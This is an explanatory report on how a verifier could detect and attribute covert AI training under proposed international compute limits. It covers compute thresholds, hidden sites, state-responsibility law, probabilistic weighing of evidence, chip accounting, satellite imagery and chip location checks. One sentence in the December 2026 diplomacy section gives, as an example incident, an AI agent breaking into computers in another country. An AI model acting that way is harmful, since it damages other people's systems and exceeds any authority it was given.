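# Attributing covert AI training: how to combine evidence and how much proof to require

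## What covert AI training is and what attributing it means

Covert AI training means secretly training an AI model in breach of an agreement or law that forbids the training or requires the developer to declare it. Attributing it means judging who did what, where and on whose authority. The verifier, the party that weighs the evidence, may be a single state, a joint commission of two rivals or an international body. As of December 2026, no treaty limiting AI training is in force, so nobody has had to make this judgement under one. Researchers have drafted several agreements, however, and all of them would need a way to detect cheating.

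To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The largest models take thousands of chips and months to train. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that outsiders could check on how these chips are used because they are expensive and specialised. Most other proposals also start from the hardware.

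Training is covert in this sense only if it is secret and breaks an agreement or law, since companies often keep training runs quiet for ordinary commercial reasons. The proposed rules differ considerably. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above a certain size. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a milder agreement, in which either country may train a model of any size if it declares the run in advance and accepts monitoring. A run above the size limit would break the ban even if it were declared, but would break the milder rule only if its owner kept it secret. OpenAI said it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company that secretly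 resumed training after a voluntary pause like this would break its promise, but not an agreement or law of the kind meant here.

### Training compute and the proposed limits

Most of the draft rules measure a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform from start to finish. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second. A compute threshold is the total above which a rule applies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

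In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four include a numerical limit on training compute. Training would be illegal above 10^24 operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in those of Miotti and colleagues and of Anthony Aguirre, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Three of the four also have a lower threshold, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. This threshold is 10^22 operations for Scher and colleagues, and 10^25 for both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre.

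Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they chose a low threshold, which some existing models exceed. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 x 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 x 10^24. A new run of either size would be illegal under their draft and legal under the other three, though it might still be monitored.

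How long does it take to break a limit? A common yardstick is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. In training it performs perhaps 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40 percent of its theoretical peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. For 10,000 of them:

10,000 x (4 x 10^14) = 4 x 10^18 operations a second

10^25 / (4 x 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

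The same sum for other limits and other numbers of chips gives this:

| Limit (operations) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, and the table applies to those too. Its accuracy depends on the assumed speed, so if the operator wastes half the chips' time, every entry doubles. The table shows what a set of chips could do, which is an upper bound on what anyone did with them.

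A strict limit on training compute is harder to police than a loose one because breaking it takes fewer chips and less time. Breaking a limit of 10^27 operations takes something like 100,000 chips and most of a year. Breaking a limit of 10^24 takes a thousand chips and a month, and a site of that size is already well below the point where outsiders can reliably spot it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, confine their methods to compute use on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 x 10^24 operations, so the lowest of the four limits is below the range those methods aim to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a threshold would also have to fall over time to keep catching the same dangers, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute.

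### Hidden facilities, hidden workloads and scattered chips

A violator has to put the chips somewhere, and where they are decides what a verifier has to find out.

A hidden facility is a computing site that its owner never declared. The verifier does not know about the site, and nobody will hand over its logs because officially it does not exist.

A hidden workload is undeclared training inside a data centre the verifier knows about. Inspectors may even have visited the site, but the verifier is unsure what the chips were doing during a particular period. Baker and colleagues warn of a large leap from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. An operator might report that its chips were running inference, which means answering customers' questions with a finished model, when some of them were training a new one. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the same cluster may serve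 permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a monitor who looks closely enough to rule out training will also learn things its owner wants to keep private.

The remaining possibility is to spread one run over many small sites. Twenty sites with 500 H100s each have 10,000 chips in total, and they would reach 10^25 operations in the same 29 days if the slow connections between them did not delay training (in practice they do). Each site's share is 5 x 10^23, which is under even the strictest of the proposed limits. An inspector could measure all twenty perfectly and find no run over the limit, unless somebody also showed that the sites were training one model for the same party. That is why War on the Rocks treats a clandestine cluster as a detection problem but a run split between firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution.

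One rule already in force adds up capacity across sites. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to computing power that foreign data centres rent out over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The count includes linked data centres that share workloads. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed used above, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in 39 days. The rule depends mainly on who the customer is, though The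 Vanguard USA notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies. It does not limit the size of a training run.

Baker and colleagues note that a violator might mix these methods, combining a little unaccounted-for time in declared data centres with the use of a few undeclared ones and keeping each piece small.

### Detection, attribution and compliance

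Arguments about whether a country "got caught" often mix up detection, attribution and compliance. Detection means determining whether something is there. Attribution means determining what it is, who is behind it and on whose authority they acted. Compliance is about whether it breaks the rule. A verifier can answer one of these questions well and still be unable to answer the others.

A much older negotiation failed because the parties could detect an event without always knowing what it was. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. On-site inspections would have helped, but Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. As War on the Rocks recounts, the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

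With AI, establishing what happened is at least as hard as establishing who did it, and there can be several parties to identify. Suppose a verifier establishes that a large training run took place in a rented data centre. The building's owner may know nothing about it. The customer may be a shell company for a developer abroad, and the developer may have acted on a ministry's orders, with its quiet tolerance, or against its explicit instructions. Few people would want to treat a government that never knew about a violation on its territory the same as one that ordered it.

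Compliance then depends on the exact wording of the rule, and the verifier sometimes has to collect more facts to apply it. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, which means further training of an existing model. A verifier that had measured a run at exactly 5 x 10^23 operations would still need to know whether the run started from an existing model. If it did, the run was illegal; otherwise, it was legal with approval and monitoring.

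The way a rule is drafted can make a breach easier or harder to prove. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the chips themselves pose little threat, but an inspector could show a breach by counting them, without proving that any training took place. The American rule on rented computing power makes a breach harder to prove, because the whole case can depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement could also define refusing inspection as a violation in its own right, which would allow a finding of non-compliance without settling whether secret training took place.

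Deciding what to do about a violation is a separate step, often taken by a different body. Baker and colleagues give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks on nuclear programmes but refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

### Four terms for weighing evidence

Evidence of covert training will rarely be conclusive, so a verifier has to say how much each piece should change its opinion. A kitchen smoke alarm example, with invented numbers, illustrates the four main terms used to do this.

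Suppose that ten out of 100,000 evenings of cooking end in a fire. The starting probability of a fire on any one evening, before anyone hears an alarm, is 1 in 10,000. The alarm goes off in nine of the ten fires, so its detection rate is 90 percent. Its false-alarm rate is 2 percent, because it also goes off on 2 percent of the evenings without a fire, mostly due to burnt toast. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 2, or 45, which means the alarm is 45 times as likely to go off when there is a fire as when there is not.

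The alarm is a good one, but over those 100,000 evenings it sounds nine times for fires and about 2,000 times for toast, so when it sounds, the chance of a fire is only about 1 in 220. The 90 percent is the share of fires that set off the alarm, which is easy to mistake for the chance that the house is burning when the alarm sounds.

Suppose the cook remembers leaving a pan of oil on the stove, and would have put the chance of a fire at 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9, before hearing the alarm. The alarm is unchanged, so it still multiplies the odds by 45, making them 5 to 1 in favour of a fire, or 83 percent. A satellite image or an informant's report changes the odds of covert training in the same way, but nobody has 100,000 comparable cases from which to calculate the multiplier.

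### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not limits on how much of it anyone trains. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect at most a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The governments would then tell each other what a model had done, but perhaps nothing about how it was trained.

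The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay dated December 3, Trager (2026) sees little hope at the moment of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development and argues for an international standard-setting body instead.

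Companies have gone further than governments, at least in what they propose, and some of their proposals would change what a verifier has to look for. On November 30 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews, it wants to set common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Enforcing those benchmarks would require testing the model, not just counting chips. The same day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models and possibly to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Under such a law, a training run of legal size could still be covert training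 if the developer had skipped the assessment.

The accusations that governments and companies currently make concern offences other than covert training, such as chip smuggling and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists smuggled American chips and distillation among the ways Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. A smuggling case is about who obtained the chips and a distillation case is about whose model supplied the training data, so neither requires proof of how large a training run was.

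## Framing the charge, the innocent explanations and the starting probability

An accusation of covert training is really several claims at once. For a suspected site, the full charge has five elements:

1. There are AI chips in the building.
2. The chips are training a model.
3. The training run is over the limit.
4. A particular company or agency is operating it.
5. A state directed the operator, or knew what it was doing.

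Evidence for one element of the charge often has no bearing on the next. Will DePue, who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, recently analysed the weights (the internal numbers) of openly released Chinese models and found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. These traces are evidence of the type of chip and its use in training. But Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the developers may have used other chips too, and that the Blackwells may have been in a data centre outside China, in which case using them may not have broken the export law.

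Suppose a verifier does well and is 90 percent sure of each element. If the five are independent, the probability that all of them are true is:

0.9 x 0.9 x 0.9 x 0.9 x 0.9 = 0.59

So the whole charge is only 59 percent likely, although no single part looks weak. To be 90 percent sure of the whole charge, the verifier would have to be about 98 percent sure of each part.

In practice the elements are not independent. A run can't be over the limit unless there is a run, and a defector who is right about the operator is probably right about the chips as well. If five elements are each 90 percent likely, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, depending on how they are related. It is safer to take them in order and estimate how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true. If each estimate is 90 percent, the product is again 59 percent, but this calculation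 doesn't assume independence.

A verifier can also make an accusation with fewer elements. With the same numbers, "someone carried out an illegal training run in this building" has a probability of 73 percent, because it needs only the first three. Adding the operator's name lowers the probability to 66 percent, and adding the state lowers it to 59 percent.

### When a private operator's act counts as a state's

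*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes three kinds of potential violator: a secret state project, an established AI developer, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. International law treats them very differently. The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments rely heavily on these articles, although they are not a treaty.

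Under Article 4, the actions of a state's organs, including ministries, armies and intelligence agencies, are acts of the state. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in their official capacity. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare covert AI development a serious offence, even for people whose superiors order it. Such a declaration might deter a rogue ministry, but the state would still be responsible for what the ministry did.

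A private company's conduct is harder to attribute to a state. Under Article 8, it counts as an act of the state only if the company was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership is not enough by itself, according to the Commission's commentary. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran.

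Courts disagree about how much control Article 8 should require. In 1986 the ICJ considered the case of the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force that the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that the Contras' abuses would be American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. The state had to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity as well as pay for it, but did not have to direct each operation. The ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, though it accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international.

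Suppose that a ministry pays for a private laboratory's data centre, obtains its chips and helps to plan its research, and that the laboratory then trains a model above the limit. The overall control test might cover this, if a court were willing to extend a test for armed groups to a company. The effective control test would require evidence that the ministry directed or controlled the illegal run itself, such as an order or a progress report. A verifier who wants a finding to hold up legally should expect to need such evidence.

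A government that knew about a training run and did nothing has not carried it out, but it may have broken a duty of its own. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, and the ICJ never established who had laid them. It inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, because nobody could have laid them unnoticed so close to a watched coast, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn shipping. But the court refused to infer knowledge merely because the waters were Albania's. In the 2007 case, the court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it.

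An AI agreement could make this element much easier to prove. Scher notes that the 2025 draft he wrote with colleagues requires each party to prohibit and prevent restricted research, so a government that tolerated such research would be in breach no matter who did it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further and makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. Under such a clause, a verifier would have to prove which country the operator belonged to, but not who gave the orders.

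### The innocent explanations

If a building uses a lot of electricity and its owner won't discuss it, there could be many explanations besides covert AI training. The verifier should list them early, along with what an observer would expect to see if each were true, because it is easy to explain away an awkward fact after seeing it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
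|---|---|---|
| Inference | Heavy traffic to and from customers; power use that follows their day | Almost no outside traffic for weeks |
| Scientific computing | A known institute, many users, jobs of different lengths, published results | One job occupying every chip for months |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Flat power use, single-purpose mining machines, shutdowns when electricity is expensive | Deliveries of AI chips or fast networking equipment |
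| Other steady industrial load | Raw materials going in, products or waste coming out | No goods entering or leaving |
| Permitted military use | Guards, a government customer, refusal of visits | Staff and money that lead back to a commercial AI developer |
| Declaration error | Chips recorded at the wrong address, ordinary security, a quick correction | False company names, or repeated errors that always hide chips |

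These are tendencies, and some are weak. Inference is especially hard to rule out because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model runs inference to produce many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that score well. An operator can also run inference during the day and training at night.

Permitted military use is also hard to distinguish from covert training because it would produce nearly all the same evidence, including the secrecy. The owner may also have good reasons not to reveal which it is.

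The list also needs explanations in which the company is guilty of something other than covert training. A company that smuggled chips and used them to serve paying customers would have broken export law without secretly training anything, but it would still have false invoices, a shell company and a strong reluctance to admit visitors. If the verifier compares covert training only with innocent activity, all the evidence of smuggling will look like evidence of training.

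### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a standard procedure for comparing explanations like these. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one item of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst tries to eliminate hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others.

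The grid is meant to stop people from collecting support for the answer they already like. Steady power use is consistent with training, mining and an industrial process, so it does little to separate them. Guards are consistent with training, military work and smuggling. A delivery of fast networking equipment is more useful evidence because it is hard to reconcile with mining or a factory, though it still leaves inference, science and military work as possible explanations. Heuer uses the term "diagnosticity" for how well a piece of evidence separates the explanations.

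Experiments testing whether ACH works are not encouraging. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked people to weigh evidence about the cause of an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. ACH reduced their tendency to favour their initial view, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, trained some of a group of 50 intelligence analysts in ACH, then gave them all a problem with a calculable right answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the analysts with no set method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, examined analysts' written working and found that those trained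 in ACH had skipped some of its steps. The 2018 and 2019 papers share two authors and appear to draw on the same analysts, so they shouldn't count as separate failures.

The ACH grid may be part of the problem. It uses the same "inconsistent" mark for a slightly surprising fact and a nearly impossible one, and it has no place to record how common each explanation was to begin with. Cryptocurrency mines and badly completed forms are presumably more common than secret training sites. ACH is still a reasonable way to make sure that analysts consider smuggling, but it shouldn't be used to calculate the final probability.

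Many analysts in the study by Mandel and colleagues gave probabilities that did not add up to 100 percent across the possible answers. When the researchers adjusted the figures so that they did, and then combined the answers of several analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent. A verifier could easily copy this by having several people work separately, asking each to assign a probability to every explanation, and averaging the results.

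### Where a starting probability comes from

Nobody has a list of past covert training runs from which to calculate a starting probability. A verifier can instead estimate how large a secret programme could be, how likely it is that one exists, and how many buildings might contain part of it. Missing chips mainly help to estimate the programme's size, while motive and past conduct help to estimate whether it exists.

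Some chips will always be missing from the records for ordinary reasons, such as breakage, resale or clerical mistakes, and others because somebody hid them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Fernholz cites Epoch for a figure of about two million advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, but that is a count of chips, not H100-equivalents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

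*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is mainly a recommendation, called Plan A, that the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and put their chips under mutual audit. Its supplement on covert projects estimates, with an 80 percent interval, that a Chinese diversion effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the deal, that it is good at hiding chips, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

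The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these small percentages amount to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The group's story uses a covert project of about 500,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the percentages are low because most chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and investigators could trace most of the others through the sales records of Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and similar companies. That would find about 98.5 percent of them.

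The estimate depends on a good deal of judgement. In *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, Larsen (2026) writes that members of the team that made it had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. In the online discussion of the plan by AI Futures Project, one reader put the chance that spies would find a covert project above 70 percent and argued that most of its chips would fail after about five years of use. Neither point contradicts the estimate, which covers only what a state could divert by the start of the deal, but they do mean that the figure for missing chips should shrink as the years pass.

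Scher's work, however, suggests that a secret project could improve its methods on equipment that nobody is likely to notice, and so get more out of whatever hardware it had hidden. He cites research showing that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments would still need more chips and be easier to detect.

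The Plan A estimate is about "unambiguous evidence". This matters for attribution because a project that left none could still leave a large amount of ambiguous evidence, which is what a verifier would normally have to work with. The estimate is also conditional on a state trying to cheat, and doesn't include the probability that it would try.

People disagree most about motive. The reader who expected spies to succeed also thought that neither government would try a covert project, because they would agree to a deal this strict only if both were truly afraid of AI. Another reader replied that fear would make them set a lower limit but wouldn't remove the incentive to break it, because each side would still gain power by having a somewhat better AI than its rival. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.

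The benefit of cheating depends on how fast a small project could move. Larsen gives the group's best guess that cutting computing power tenfold would make the final, self-accelerating stage of AI development about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat, but it might still want a hidden reserve if it expected the deal to collapse.

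Past conduct is useful only if it resembles the offence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments are good evidence of a supply route, but weaker evidence that Beijing would break an AI treaty, because the smugglers were evading American rules that China never agreed to. Smuggled chips also aren't usually a sign of secret models, since the developers in DePue's analysis had released their models for anyone to download. A record of breaking other arms control agreements, or of obstructing inspectors, would be more relevant.

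### A fictional building with a starting probability of 1 percent

This example and all its numbers are invented. Two rival states have signed an agreement that bans training runs above 10^25 operations and requires owners to declare any large computing site. One of the two countries contains an undeclared building with a 10-megawatt electricity supply. Local records describe the building as an industrial plant.

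An H100 needs around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, so the building could run about 7,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, they would reach the limit in 41 days. Newer chips would reach it sooner on the same power.

The verifier has traced most of the country's chips but cannot account for 70,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill ten such buildings. After considering motive and past conduct, its analysts put the chance that these chips are in a secret training programme at 20 percent. They also count 200 undeclared buildings in the country that have a supply of about this size and no confirmed use. If there is a programme, ten of the 200 belong to it, so for any one building:

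0.20 x (10 / 200) = 0.01, or 1 percent

This is the probability that the building is being used for a training run above the limit, which covers the first three elements of the charge. The operator's identity and the state's role need separate estimates.

The 1 percent is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If the analysts thought a secret programme was only 5 percent likely, it would fall to 0.25 percent; at 60 percent, it would rise to 3 percent. If there were 1,000 candidate buildings instead of 200, it would be 0.2 percent. The number of buildings is the easiest figure to overlook, because political arguments tend to be about whether the other side is cheating. A careful verifier would repeat its calculations with several of these starting probabilities. At 1 percent, the odds are 99 to 1 against, so the evidence about the building would have to be 99 times as probable under the charge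 as under the alternatives just to make the charge as likely as not.

The verifier must also record what evidence went into the 1 percent. It has already used the 70,000 missing chips, so it can't present them later as fresh evidence against this building. A receipt showing that some of them went to this address would be new evidence. Similarly, if a building is on the list of 200 because of its unexplained electricity supply, the verifier can't count the supply again and needs to learn something else about the site.

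## Physical and hardware evidence and its error rates

Sensors and chip records are mainly evidence of the first three elements of the charge: the chips, the training and the size of the run. They reveal very little about the operator or the state behind it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI, which maps large American data centres from public sources, acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

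| Source | What it measures | Element it bears on | What else could give the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | Buildings, cooling equipment, substations, generators | Chips in the building | Ordinary data centres, factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| Chip counts | Chips sold, compared with chips that have a known owner | Chips, but for a whole country | Breakage, resale, poor estimates |
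| Chip location check | How far a chip can be from a trusted server | Chips in the building | Broken chips, power cuts, lost connections |
| Power meter on the site | Changes in power draw, several times a second | Training | Other large loads that repeat about once a second |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Changes in the current to one chip | Training | Test jobs that go through the motions of training |
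| The chip's own sensors | Power, temperature, memory use | Training | Other work with a similar pattern; forged readings |
| Total energy | Electricity used over a whole period | Run over the limit | Permitted work done inefficiently |

### Satellite images and small sites

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 10-megawatt data centre has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, and much of the equipment for doing this stands outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an observer would see at different sizes, allowing about 1 kilowatt for each H100. (At the 1.4 kilowatts assumed for the fictional building, the same power runs about 30 percent fewer chips.)

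A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, although the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. For 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers are enough, and these also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with a few outdoor air-conditioning units, a type found at 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

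These percentages give rough likelihood ratios. If every AI site had a cooling tower, a tower would be about 33 times as probable on a small AI site as on an ordinary commercial building of the same size. For very large buildings, the ratio would be just over 2. Both ratios are too high, since some data centres cool their chips with air and have no towers.

The ratio also depends on the comparison with ordinary commercial buildings, which is the wrong one for the fictional building, supposedly an industrial plant. Factories that use 10 megawatts often need large cooling equipment too. Suppose a quarter of the innocent buildings on the verifier's list of 200 have similar equipment and every secret site would have it. The ratio is then only 4. (The quarter is invented, like the rest of the example.)

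The main test of how small a data centre can be before satellite images miss it used a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range recognition starts to fail. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are invisible, because a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They don't think anyone could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000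 H100-equivalents.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI warns that sites much larger than 10 megawatts can also be hard to find, since some below 100 megawatts are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, also describes ordinary satellite images as poor for finding data centres from scratch but much better for following construction. In April 2025, for example, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundations still missing.

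Images also give a rough idea of capacity. Epoch AI counted the cooling units at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and estimated that the site used between 200 and 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300. A verifier with only the image would therefore be uncertain by a factor of 2.5 about how quickly the site could reach a training limit.

The same site provided a much clearer case of a broken rule. In the spring of 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, when the permits on offer to xAI covered 15. The company began removing turbines after public complaints. Because the permits limited the number of turbines, which people could count in photographs, nobody had to work out what the chips inside were doing.

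Thermal images could help indicate whether a site is running. SatVu, a company that sells them, says its satellites can capture activity day and night at 3.5-metre resolution, according to DataCentreNews UK. But SatVu also proposes to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns this way, so a hot roof would do little to distinguish covert training from an industrial process.

### Counting the world's chips

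A verifier can also add up the chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those with a known owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

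The figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which matches a total of 20 million. It also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 percent. Chip sales have been growing quickly, so the total will have risen since these estimates were made.

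For the largest buyers of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. It then divides this revenue among them using analysts' estimates, with small adjustments for what each company spent on equipment. Calling the chips "traced" makes this method sound more exact than it is, because it doesn't follow individual chips. If an employee of one of these companies diverted several thousand chips, the estimate would stay the same.

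These accounts also have margins of error too large for anyone to tell from them that one secret building's worth of chips was missing. Epoch AI's estimate for the chips Google designs itself ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.4 million is 20 times the 70,000 missing from the fictional country, and would fill 200 buildings like the one under suspicion.

Even perfect ownership records would not show hidden workloads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not who uses them, and most leading AI developers train on chips that belong to someone else.

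Counting chips works much better inside a building. An inspector who finds 7,000 AI chips at an address where the register lists none has established the first element of the charge. Without a visit, sales and customs records can sometimes connect a particular shipment to an address.

### Checking where a chip is

Chips might also be able to prove their own location. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that researchers are still working out whether this is feasible.

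The usual proposal for locating a chip relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the round trip is at most 200 kilometres and the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the key is nearby. A slow reply might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a bad connection.

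A chip may fail to reply for many ordinary reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 percent of registered chips fail to reply in a typical week because they have broken, lost power or lost their connection, and that a chip in a secret site would never reply. A missing reply is then 50 times as probable if the chip is hidden as if it isn't. But chips tend to stop replying in groups, since one power cut can affect a thousand of them, so the verifier can't multiply by 50 for each chip. A missing reply also doesn't show where the chip is. The operator can address the suspicion by showing the chips to an inspector, even if they no longer work.

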